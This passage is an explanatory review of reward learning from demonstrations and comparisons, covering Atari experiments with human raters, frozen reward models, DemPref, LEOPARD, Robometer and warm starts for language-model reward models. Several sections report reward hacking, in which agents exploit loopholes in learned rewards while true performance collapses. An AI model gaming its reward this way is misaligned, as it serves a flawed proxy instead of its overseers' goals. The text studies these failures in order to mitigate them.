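The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about extra demonstrations thought that training on the true score might be the proper baseline, because the simulated annotator gives the agent indirect access to that score. The team considers that comparison unfair, because the annotator judged at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, less than 1%. Both points are reasonable. The simulated results show how the combination works when the annotator's judgments match the measure of success almost perfectly.

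### Human raters

The team repeated the version without automatic labels with human contractors, who made 6,800 or 3,400 comparisons. Their comparisons led to better results than the program's only in Beamrider, similar results in most games, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

The main reason is that the contractors wanted something other than points. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they often rewarded play that looked promising. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked clips down when the character died, even though dying costs no points, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. The researchers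 had expected this to help in the hard games, but it created what they call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Demonstrations gave more consistent guidance about where to explore.

Ordinary mistakes explain some of the rest, as the contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. When the team added errors to the program's labels, similar error rates made little difference in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

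The human results are less certain for two reasons. The team had only one run with the full set of human comparisons for each game. The contractors also labelled clips only about every six hours, or once every 12 iterations, whereas the program labelled them after each iteration. The human-trained reward models therefore lagged further behind the policy, which could account for part of the difference.

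### Freezing the reward model

In a last experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the beginning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept climbing while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. The team suspects that timing is part of the explanation. The reward models matched the true score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment.

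The original agents found such loopholes too, and their scores sometimes dropped for a while. But once an agent used a loophole often, the annotator saw clips of it and marked them as worse, and the next update lowered their reward. The team saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. A finished model has therefore been corrected for the loopholes its own policy found, but a new policy may find others. The three games that failed were also those where automatic labels had helped most. Demonstrations had helped the agent reach places where it could score, but they hadn't made the reward model safe to optimise without further comparisons.

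Training a new policy on the learned reward also matters for evaluation, because a high score for a policy that trained alongside its reward model is weak evidence that the reward is right in general. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used comparisons to reproduce the failure in small grid-like environments and simulated control tasks. Its severity depended on the design of the reward model and on which trajectories were in the data, and they recommend routinely training new policies on a learned reward before trusting it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses preferences to correct an existing reward function. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were still near-optimal in simulations of traffic, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, although the glucose policy got worse when it trained for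 much longer than the original had.

Continued comparisons also help language models, but they don't seem to eliminate exploitation of the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. A much larger reward model stood in for the human raters. Exploitation tended to decrease with each round, and training on the comparisons from every round, as the Atari team had done, worked best. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth with every design. Four rounds is far fewer than the 500 updates in Atari, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

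## Combining the sources in robotics and simulated control

The Atari reward models needed thousands of comparisons, partly because they had to learn from raw pixels what mattered in each game. Few people would answer thousands of questions to teach a robot arm one task. Roboticists have therefore often assumed a much simpler reward and chosen their questions carefully. They have usually used demonstrations first and comparisons second. The evidence is fairly good for collecting demonstrations first, but poor for training the reward model on them first and then on comparisons alone.

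### DemPref

Palan and colleagues designed DemPref for physical robots such as the Fetch, which has a seven-jointed arm. For a reaching task, the reward was a weighted sum of the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from an obstacle, so learning the reward meant learning three weights. DemPref keeps a probability distribution over all possible weight vectors $\omega$, called the robot's belief, instead of a single best estimate. The demonstrations set the initial belief through the unnormalised likelihood, which favours weights that match the demonstrations' raw feature values. The person's answers to questions then refine the belief.

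The demonstrations have a small weight. Palan and colleagues set $\beta_D$ to 0.1 and $\beta_C$ to 5, and the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, uses 0.02 and 1. In both cases, a unit of reward counts fifty times as much in an answer to a comparison as in a demonstration.

The robot chooses which trajectories to show. In the 2019 version it looks for a pair where either answer seems about equally likely. The journal version contains a proof that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal question by this rule, although the answer reveals nothing. The team replaced the rule with expected information gain,

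$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(q \mid Q, \omega)\big],$$

where $Q$ is the question, $q$ the answer and $H$ the uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, given their own weights. For two identical trajectories both terms are 1, so the gain is zero. For example, a car that knows its owner wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour could try to halve the range by asking about 24.9 against 25.1, but hardly anyone could answer. In user tests on two simulated tasks and the real arm, people found the new questions significantly easier. The rule also provides a stopping point: the robot subtracts a cost from each question's expected gain and stops when no question is worth asking.

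### Why the questions come last

The team also states a theorem that asking questions after the demonstrations gives at least as much information, in expectation, as asking them before. The argument is simple for one question. The robot has no influence over the demonstrations, so their content is the same whenever they arrive. For any given question, the final belief is a product of the same factors in either order, so the order can matter only by changing which question the robot chooses. After seeing the demonstrations, the robot can still ask the question it would have asked without them, and it asks a different one only if that has a higher expected gain, so on average it learns at least as much.

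The published proof extends this to a series of questions in one line, but that step doesn't hold in general. DemPref picks one question at a time without planning ahead, and the best first question can leave the robot with a worse second one. Suppose the robot has to learn whether a person wants the arm low and whether they want it far from the obstacle. It can ask two of three questions, "Low?", "Far?" and "Both?", and the person always answers correctly. With even odds on each preference, "Low?" provides one bit of information and "Both?" only 0.81, so the robot asks "Low?", then "Far?", and learns both preferences.

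Now suppose a demonstration comes first and raises the probability of each preference to 80%. "Both?" has a 64% chance of a yes, so it provides 0.94 bits on average, compared with 0.72 for each of the other two questions, and the robot asks it. If the answer is no, three possibilities remain, and one more question can't always separate them. If demonstrations indicate each preference correctly 80% of the time, seeing one first lowers the average total information from 2 bits to 1.96. A robot that planned the whole series of questions optimally would avoid this loss, because it could always ignore the demonstration, but such planning usually takes too much computation.

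The theorem has two other limits. It measures information using the robot's model of people, so if that model is wrong, the robot can become more certain while its estimate moves away from the true reward. It also takes the demonstrations as given, so it doesn't help a team decide whether to spend the next five minutes on a demonstration or on questions. Questions may be the better choice when the demonstrator is clumsy, as Ghosal and colleagues found in simulation.

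In practice, the order of demonstrations and questions seems to matter only a little. The team drew 100 random rewards for each of four simulated tasks and gave the robot 15 questions. The robot learned the most accurate weights when it saw one demonstration first. The weights were slightly less accurate when it chose its questions without the demonstration and added the demonstration to its belief afterwards. They were much less accurate with no demonstration, especially during the first few questions. The demonstration was the best available trajectory under the true reward, so the team raised $\beta_D$ to 0.2. They used only one because the gap between the two orders became very small with more demonstrations.

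### How many questions a demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues measured how many fewer questions the robot needs after a demonstration, using a driving simulator, a lunar lander and a simulated Fetch arm. They scored the robot's belief by its average cosine similarity to the true weights, which is 1 if the robot has found them exactly. After one demonstration and 10 questions, DemPref was as accurate as questions alone after 30 in driving, 35 on the lander and 20 on the arm. According to the paper, each run had 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 presumably come from longer runs or from extrapolation. The users were simulated, and the robot chose its questions by the older rule, which the theorem doesn't cover.

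More demonstrations didn't always help. On the lander, three worked better than one, and in driving they helped only during the first ten questions. On the arm, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues suggest that good demonstrations are harder to provide on the arm, so additional ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights. But these demonstrations came from an optimiser that knew the true reward, not from a person controlling the arm. The missing normaliser could have the same effect, because three similar demonstrations pull the weights three times as hard towards their raw feature values, even if every demonstration is perfect.

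The team also tried including the demonstration as an option in the questions. The simulated person ranks it alongside two new trajectories, and the top-ranked option replaces the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. On the lander, 10 of these questions worked as well as about 20 ordinary ones when the demonstration was poor, and about 15 when it was good. These questions also let the person rank the robot's trajectory above the demonstration, which the initial belief does not allow.

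In a user study, 15 people trained the real arm both with IRL, using five demonstrations, and with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions. The team chose these amounts because they led to similarly accurate rewards for a simulated user. The team then trained policies on the learned rewards and ran them on the arm with the obstacle and goal in new positions. Participants thought the robot did the task better with DemPref and preferred DemPref for future use (both $p = 0.02$), but they did not find it significantly easier to use ($p = 0.30$). Several struggled to steer the arm, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the robot to compute each question.

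The IRL robot often didn't reach for the goal because it had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly, and the obstacle was closer to the robot in one of the test layouts. This is good evidence that 15 comparisons are more useful than four more demonstrations by people who find the controls hard. The study didn't test comparisons alone, so only the simulations provide evidence that the demonstration helped.

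### LEOPARD

In DemPref, the belief after the last question is a product of factors from every demonstration and every answer, just as if the robot had fitted all the data at once. The staged procedure for neural networks instead trains the reward model on demonstrations and then on comparisons alone, so the demonstrations affect the final model only through the weights learned in the first stage. Brown and colleagues, who introduced LEOPARD in 2025, warn that the reward model may forget what only the demonstrations contained.

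LEOPARD trains on both sources in every round. Its loss is

$$-\sum_i \log \frac{e^{\beta_D r_\theta(\xi_i)}}{e^{\beta_D r_\theta(\xi_i)} + \sum_{\xi \in W_i} e^{\beta_D r_\theta(\xi)}} \;-\; \sum_j \log \sigma\big(\beta_C[r_\theta(\xi_j^+) - r_\theta(\xi_j^-)]\big),$$

plus a penalty on rewards that change abruptly from one step to the next. The set $W_i$ contains the agent's stored trajectories and any demonstrations that rank below $\xi_i$. If the team has recordings of failures, the method can rank those below the agent's behaviour in the same way.

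For example, suppose $\beta_D = 1$, a demonstration has a reward of 2 and the agent has three stored trajectories with a reward of 0. The fraction is then $e^2/(e^2+3) = 0.71$. If the agent finds a loophole that raises the reward of one trajectory to 4, the fraction falls to 0.12. The next update therefore lowers that trajectory's reward, even if no rater sees it. Unfortunately, because LEOPARD's contrasts include the agent's later behaviour, unlike the automatic labels in Atari, the loss also lowers the reward of a strategy that really is better than the demonstration. Only the comparisons can then show that the agent has overtaken the demonstrator.

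#### The experiments

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks. In Half Cheetah and Ant the agent controls a walking robot, in Lunar Lander it has to land a spacecraft safely, and in Cliff Walking it crosses a grid next to a drop. A program generated the comparisons and was more likely to make an error when two clips had similar true rewards. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so they were probably far better than what most people would produce.

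The staged baseline was DeepIRL, a neural-network version of IRL, followed by training on comparisons. The other baseline was adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP). The team ran every setting with 16 random seeds and eight rounds of reward and policy training. Methods that used both sources received half as many demonstrations and half as many comparisons as the single-source versions. The table lists the average final true reward, using the best of several training lengths for each baseline and task.

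| Method | Data | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | Both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD | Demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD | Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| DeepIRL, then comparisons | Both | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| DeepIRL | Demonstrations | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| AILP | Both | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
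| AILP | Demonstrations | −45 | 554 | −100 | 555 |

With both sources, LEOPARD beat the two baselines on every task by a wide margin. However, the staged baseline is suspiciously weak, since it did worse on all four tasks than DeepIRL with demonstrations alone. The comparison stage may have erased what the model learned from the demonstrations, which would support the case for joint training. The staged baseline also had only half as many demonstrations as DeepIRL alone, which might explain much of the drop. The published scores aren't enough to separate these explanations.

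LEOPARD also had the advantage of using rankings of the demonstrations, which the baselines couldn't use, and an automatic stopping rule that doesn't work with DeepIRL's unbounded loss. The AILP baseline kept the original method's loss functions but left out its exploration phase and its way of selecting comparisons, to make the methods more comparable. The results therefore don't show how well the full AILP method works.

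The LEOPARD rows provide a cleaner test of whether combining helps, because the method stays the same. The combination had the highest average of the three on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking, and demonstrations alone had the highest on Lunar Lander and Ant. Demonstrations alone beat the combination on Lunar Lander by about twice the standard error of the difference, but on each of the other three tasks the two differed by less than one standard error. So the experiments don't establish that adding comparisons to good demonstrations improves the result. They do show that comparisons alone can work poorly, since on Cliff Walking that version never learned to reach the goal reliably. The combination came first or second on all four tasks, so it may be useful to a team that can't tell in advance which source suits its task.

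Failed demonstrations gave uneven results. Trained on both successful and failed demonstrations, LEOPARD scored 883 on Cliff Walking, the highest of any LEOPARD mixture, but only 754 on Ant, far below its score with successful demonstrations alone. The Cliff Walking scores exclude runs in which the agent repeatedly walked off the cliff. This removed two of the 16 runs for LEOPARD with both sources and seven for the staged baseline at the setting in the table.

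### Other joint methods

Several other methods fit both sources together but differ in what they compare a demonstration with. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) treats imitation as a game in which the reward must satisfy rankings between behaviours while the policy maximises that reward. Its case for using both sources is that even unlimited expert data doesn't determine a complete order of all trajectories, while preferences alone require many judgments. *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (2024) starts from preferences over existing recordings. In one of its examples, the recordings show an arm pushing a cylinder to a target, but the new agent's arm is at first far from the cylinder. The reward model has learned to rank good pushes and may be useless for ranking failed attempts to reach the cylinder. The method therefore generates artificial preferences for the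 recordings over the agent's behaviour, much as LEOPARD does with demonstrations.

Adversarial imitation makes it harder to learn one reward from both demonstrations and comparisons, because an ordinary classifier's signal becomes constant once the policy matches the demonstrations, while comparisons are judgments about a reward that shouldn't change just because the policy has improved. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (2023) calls the classifier's output a "differential reward" for this reason, and adds a preference loss designed to work with it.

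Mehta and Losey's method for robots also learns from corrections, where a person pushes the arm onto a better path while it is moving. According to Brown and colleagues, the method treats a demonstration as better than slightly altered versions of it, which it generates using a model of the arm's joints. Small alterations can teach the reward model about near misses, which LEOPARD's contrasts rarely do. But a jerky demonstration might well be worse than a smoothed version of it, so the method also requires a competent demonstrator. Brown and colleagues object that the method ignores how much better a demonstration is than trajectories that differ more from it, and that it can't work outside robotics.

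Metz and colleagues, who averaged separate reward models instead of fitting one loss, found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well it trained policies. Rewards learned from demonstrations correlated less well with the true reward than those from most other feedback types, yet on a simulated humanoid they trained policies that came close to expert performance. On Ant, some rewards with a high correlation trained poor policies. A robotics team therefore has to train policies on the rewards to find out whether the combination helped. In preliminary experiments, averaging a selection of feedback types worked better than averaging all six.

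### Robometer

DemPref and LEOPARD learn a new reward for every task. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model for many tasks and robots. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that processes text and video, and trained it on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. The reward model takes a written instruction and a video and estimates, frame by frame, how much of the task is complete, and this estimate serves as the reward.

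The loss is an unweighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}.$$

Successful demonstrations supply the progress labels, which rise linearly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. For the preference loss, the model compares two videos and predicts which one better fulfils the instruction. The success loss trains the model to detect when the task is finished.

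The training program builds the pairs without human judgments by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one, the requested task with a different task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards. Many of these pairs resemble demonstration contrasts, except that the worse video comes from a recording instead of the policy in training. The label is also less likely to become wrong than in LEOPARD, because a recording of a failed attempt doesn't improve during training.

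The preference loss affects the reward indirectly. One output predicts which video is preferred, and it shares most of the network with a separate output that estimates progress. A failed attempt usually has no progress label, because nobody has measured how far the robot got before failing. Training on a comparison between that attempt and a success changes the shared part of the network, and therefore the progress estimates. In a joint likelihood, the comparison would directly raise one reward and lower the other.

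Liang and colleagues tested each ingredient on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured how well the final rewards ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 is the correct order throughout and 0 is chance. Training without the preference loss gave 0.31. Adding the loss raised the score to 0.54, even without any failed attempts in the training data, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The model's score for tracking progress in successful videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95, so demonstrations were enough to teach it that skill, but comparisons made it better at distinguishing failures from successes.

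The benefit carried over to policy training on two simulated tasks, where the complete version needed fewer attempts to learn than versions with components removed. On a real robot, 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with Robometer's reward raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for another reward model, RoboReward. The models differ in more than the preference loss, and each success rate comes from 20 trials, so this result is stronger evidence about the whole system than about combining sources.

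### When each schedule worked

Collecting demonstrations first makes sense when the robot chooses its own questions and the reward has only a few features. A single demonstration can then save 10 to 25 questions. Most of that benefit remains if the demonstration comes later, so a team that already has comparisons can still add one. If people find the robot hard to control, it seems better to collect only one demonstration and use the remaining time for questions.

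For neural-network rewards, LEOPARD's results favour keeping demonstrations in the loss throughout training, at least when the demonstrations are excellent and feedback is scarce. When the agent can outperform its demonstrator, always preferring the demonstrations could hold it back, and phasing them out may work better, as it did for the policy's demonstration loss in Enduro.

None of these experiments changed only the schedule. LEOPARD and its staged baseline had different loss functions, stopping rules and information about the demonstrations, and Robometer had no staged baseline. A cleaner test would run LEOPARD twice with the same data, but remove the demonstrations from the loss after the first few rounds in one run. Repeating this with demonstrators of different skill would show at what point continued training on demonstrations starts to limit the agent's performance.

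## Choosing the checkpoint a language-model reward model starts from

Robometer started from a model that already processed text and video, so it didn't have to learn what a cup or a sentence is from robot recordings. Language-model reward models also start from an already trained model, and demonstrations influence most of them mainly through those starting weights. This training uses demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, as LEOPARD's staged baseline did, but its first stage trains the network to write rather than to score behaviour.

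### Replacing the output layer

At each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state. The output layer turns this into one score for every token that could come next. To build a reward model, developers remove that layer and attach a single row of weights $w$, which turns the hidden state $h$ at the end of the response into a reward:

$$r(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y).$$

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, describe the usual method, which they trace to Stiennon and colleagues, among others. The method is to draw $w$ at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the length of $h$. If $d$ is 3,000 and the model has 3 billion parameters, only one parameter in a million is new. The inherited features are intact, but the first scores are random, so a network that has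 just learned to reproduce a demonstration is as likely to score it below a bad answer as above it.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) improved accuracy by adding a special token to the end of every text and reading the score there. They suggest that the token helps by marking where the text stops, since one or two extra words can reverse a passage's meaning.

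With few comparisons, the inherited features largely determine what the reward model learns. Suppose developers train only $w$. Each comparison then moves $w$ along the difference $h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)$, so 500 comparisons can change it in at most 500 of its 3,000 dimensions. It keeps its random starting values in the others. Some choice of $w$ will almost always order all 500 training pairs correctly, so perfect training accuracy is weak evidence that the reward model is good. Gradient descent tends to rely on whatever differs most between the hidden states of winners and losers. If length has a large effect on the hidden state and factual accuracy a small one, the reward model learns about length first. Developers usually train the whole network, so the features can change too, but changing them takes more data.

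Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in *WorldPM*, where they trained reward models on votes from internet forums. Early in training, the model picked the higher-voted answer in 82% of pairs where it was the longer one, but in only 57% where it was the shorter. More training raised the second figure without lowering the first.

### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained model has learned to predict ordinary text but has not been trained further on instructions or preferences. Hong and colleagues start from pretrained versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B because further training might already have biased the model towards certain answers. Their choice avoids that bias, but the model still has preferences from pretraining.

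Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models included five words about relationships, such as "Love", and none about individual achievement or autonomy. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or autonomy, such as "Freedom". The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so switching from one version to the other wouldn't remove it.

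The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap was smaller when there was more data, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. After 100,000 comparisons, a reward model based on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models.

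These experiments used one-word answers and a training method that restricts how far the weights can move, so full fine-tuning might erase more of the inherited values. They also measured values rather than accuracy, and the ten public models differed in their values despite performing similarly on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Training probably leaves these inherited differences in place because few comparisons bear on questions such as whether love is better than freedom.

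### Starting from an SFT model

The standard pipeline starts the reward model from the SFT model, as Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues did. The SFT model has already adapted to the relevant prompts and format, and the team has to train it anyway.

It is less clear that imitation makes the model a better judge. Askell and colleagues gave a language model extra training in imitating the higher-voted comments on Reddit, then trained it on comparisons of summaries and on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a text. The model did about as well as one without the extra training. Reddit comments aren't summaries, so demonstrations of the task itself could help more. But the result fits the objection that likelihood treats a false statement much like an unusual choice of words.

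Replacing the output layer also discards a direct record of what the demonstrations taught. If $\pi_0$ is the model before SFT, then

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

is itself a reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. It is high for responses that SFT made more probable. Christian and colleagues checked that such a score can reveal a known change by fine-tuning Gemma to favour ten words related to authority and then looking for those words. The raw ratio was noisy, because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. Weighting it by the average of the two models' probabilities worked best of the measures they tried. A new random $w$ contains none of this score, although the hidden states that produced it are still there.

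### Starting from demonstration contrasts

Training on demonstration contrasts can put that information into the reward before any preference comparisons are available. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) compared three ways of choosing the pairs. One labels demonstrations as better than samples from the initial model, and another labels them as better than samples from the SFT model. In both cases, a person or a stronger model wrote the demonstrations, so the reward model can succeed by recognising that writer's habits. This is especially likely with samples from the SFT model, which are already closer to the demonstrations in quality. The third leaves demonstrations out of the pairs and labels SFT samples as better than samples from the initial model. Both responses then come from nearly the same model and differ mainly in what SFT changed.

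The team used GPT-4 to write 25,600 demonstrations of harmless answers and 42,700 of helpful ones, and trained the reward models with a logistic classification loss. To test a reward model, they sampled several responses from the SFT model and kept the one it scored highest. Pairs of SFT and initial samples worked best of the three. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred this reward model's selections to those of a reward model trained on human comparisons 42% of the time, and preferred the latter 23% of the time. On helpfulness, the figures were 32% and 38%. The rest were ties. GPT-4 may have favoured selections that resembled its own writing, since it also wrote the demonstrations.

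With unlimited data, the reward that best fits these pairs is the log-ratio above. Selecting responses with this reward can improve on SFT by further favoring the responses that SFT made more likely. If the initial model writes A, B and C equally often and the SFT model writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, A has the highest ratio, and choosing the highest-reward response from ten SFT samples returns A more than 99.9% of the time. This is an improvement if A is the best response, but it exaggerates the demonstrators' habits if they wrote A merely out of habit.

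Sun and van der Schaar used contrasts without any comparisons. Askell and colleagues tested contrasts as a warm start, a round of training before the comparisons. They paired highly voted Reddit comments with a language model's imitations. Training on these pairs first worked significantly better on HellaSwag and somewhat better on summaries than training first on pairs of human comments, with mixed results on ethics questions. They suspect that the advantage came from the tests. Every wrong answer in HellaSwag is machine-written, so a model that detects machine writing can do well without judging quality.

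### Starting from forum votes

People have already made millions of comparisons by voting on public forums. Askell and colleagues used the term "preference model pre-training" for training on these comparisons. They collected 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, ranked mainly by votes. They added 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, treating a passage as better after an editor had removed suspected vandalism. Their loss gave equal weight to the Bradley-Terry loss and the likelihood of the better text.

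The warm start helped more with 500 comparisons than with 5,000, but at 500 it helped only models with more than about a billion parameters. When answer A ranked above answer B, the team trained the model to prefer A labeled "good" to A labeled "bad", and B labeled "bad" to B labeled "good". Compared with training the model to rank A above B directly, this improved later accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points at 500 comparisons and 2 points at 5,000. This may be because a model that learns a full ranking of forum answers has to unlearn it where it conflicts with the raters' ranking.

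Wang and colleagues tried the same idea with 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They then fine-tuned models with and without this warm start on three sets of comparisons. The table gives the average gain in percentage points across 18 accuracy tests. It also gives scores on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts. These scores are for responses that the reward model picked from 64 samples, first without the warm start and then with it.

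| Comparisons | 7B, average gain | 7B, Arena Hard | 72B, average gain | 72B, Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 2.6 | 65.9 → 70.3 | 3.3 | 88.5 → 89.7 |
| 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 1.2 | 67.9 → 72.1 | 1.4 | 89.2 → 90.4 |
| 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 1.3 | 72.4 → 74.6 | 0.3 | 90.4 → 90.8 |

Gains on some tests were larger than the averages. With 7,000 comparisons, the warm start raised the 72B model's accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% on one test of judging code and from 69.9% to 77.2% on one test of judging mathematics. Gains on tests of people's subjective preferences were smaller.

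The rows of the table differ in dataset as well as in number of comparisons. Without the warm start, the 7B model predicted users' choices on the website Chatbot Arena about as well after 7,000 comparisons (63.3%) as after 100,000 (63.2%), so the smaller dataset may be better suited to that test. The table therefore can't show how many comparisons a warm start replaces, but it does suggest that a team with hundreds of thousands of good comparisons and a large model would gain little from one.

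### Starting from a model that tells policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, went further and pretrained a reward model, POLAR, without any judgments of quality. One language model from a pool of 184 continues a text twice, and another continues it once. POLAR receives one continuation by the first model, $A_1$, as a reference. It learns to give the same model's other continuation, $A_2$, a higher score than the other model's continuation, $B$:

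$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, A_1, A_2) - r(x, A_1, B)\big).$$

Training the 7B version of POLAR on 3.6 trillion tokens took 912 GPUs about a week. It was then fine-tuned on 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people had ranked. The best response served as the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best above the third. Fine-tuning took 16 GPUs half an hour.

Sun and van der Schaar think contrasts fail mainly when the reward model learns to recognise the author, yet POLAR's pretraining consists entirely of that task. The reference makes this less of a problem because it specifies which author to resemble. When POLAR trains a policy, the reference is a demonstration, so demonstrations affect the reward through the model's input as well as its weights. The team collected demonstrations from stronger models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, one for each of 1.25 million prompts.

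The team's ablations separate the effects of the reference from those of the pretraining. All the reward models below used the same human rankings. The policy scores are InternLM3-8B's averages over 20 benchmarks, and its average before this training was 56.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy score, 1.8B | Policy score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference, no POLAR pretraining | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.6 | 59.7 |
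| Reference only | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Reference and POLAR pretraining | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy, measured as agreement with held-out rankings, came from the reference. Pretraining barely changed accuracy but improved the trained policies by 3.1 and 2.4 points, so a team that measured only accuracy would have missed the benefit of a week on 912 GPUs. Dou and colleagues tested only one quantity of human rankings, so their results don't show whether pretraining would help more with fewer rankings. Pretraining alone was not enough, since the 1.8B model without fine-tuning had an accuracy of 66.3%, barely above the 65.5% from measuring how similar a response's text is to the reference.

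POLAR also seems to retain some of its pretraining task after fine-tuning. In one example, the question was how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference answer was one sentence long. POLAR gave a reward of 0.7 to an exact copy of the reference, −6.5 to a correct answer that first counted through the letters, and −9.5 to a one-sentence wrong answer. This ranking is correct, but the gap between the two correct answers is more than twice the gap between the longer correct answer and the wrong one. A policy trained on this reward has a strong incentive to copy the reference's style.

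### Keeping contrasts in the loss

A warm start affects the finished reward model only to the extent that later training preserves what the checkpoint learned. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM scored around 90% on two tests of spotting flawed answers. After fine-tuning, the 72B models scored 79% to 85% on the test with inserted factual errors and 87% to 90% on the test with well-written but wrong or irrelevant answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the comparisons used in fine-tuning disrupted simple features the model had already learned.

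The alternative is to keep some demonstration contrasts in the loss as a regulariser, a term that limits how far the model drifts from what it already does well:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{comparisons}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrasts}}.$$

The logistic loss suits this purpose because its gradient is tiny for pairs the model already separates well, so the contrasts affect training mainly when the model starts to separate them less well. Stored pairs of SFT and initial samples are a sensible choice because their labels don't become less accurate as the policy improves. A team could start with $\alpha$ near the Atari team's final mixture of about one contrast to seven comparisons, then try smaller and larger values.

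Askell and colleagues used a different demonstration term, the likelihood of the better text. When they left it out of the warm start, the reward model did better than usual with a few comparisons but eventually did worse than one with no warm start. They suspect that ranking alone teaches trivial features such as length, and that predicting the text makes the model keep more substantial ones. All their runs kept the likelihood term during fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that the term helps in the warm start but doesn't test whether it helps in fine-tuning.

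A regulariser can also preserve traits of the starting checkpoint that the team doesn't want. Christian and colleagues examined another group's Gemma- and Llama-based reward models. That group had kept the original output layer and added a term to preserve the model's ability to generate text. The difference in values between the Gemma- and Llama-based models was still large after more than 630,000 comparisons. The regulariser may be responsible, but nobody has trained the same models without it.

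None of these studies directly compares a warm start with keeping contrasts in the loss. The two can be combined. AIHF, a joint method for language models, starts its reward model from an SFT checkpoint and keeps learning from demonstrations.

### A procedure and its warning signs

1. Start from the SFT model whose responses the reward model will judge. The evidence that SFT improves a reward model is thin, but the checkpoint is free and already handles the format.
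2. Before training, set aside three test sets: human comparisons of two responses from the same policy, demonstration contrasts, and demonstrations paired with copies that contain one error. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error near 50% is 1.6 points, so an accuracy of 52% is indistinguishable from chance.
3. Train on comparisons alone, using 500, 5,000 and then all of them.
4. Repeat each run with a warm start on forum votes or on pairs of SFT and initial samples. If the gain disappears at the full size, leave the warm start out.
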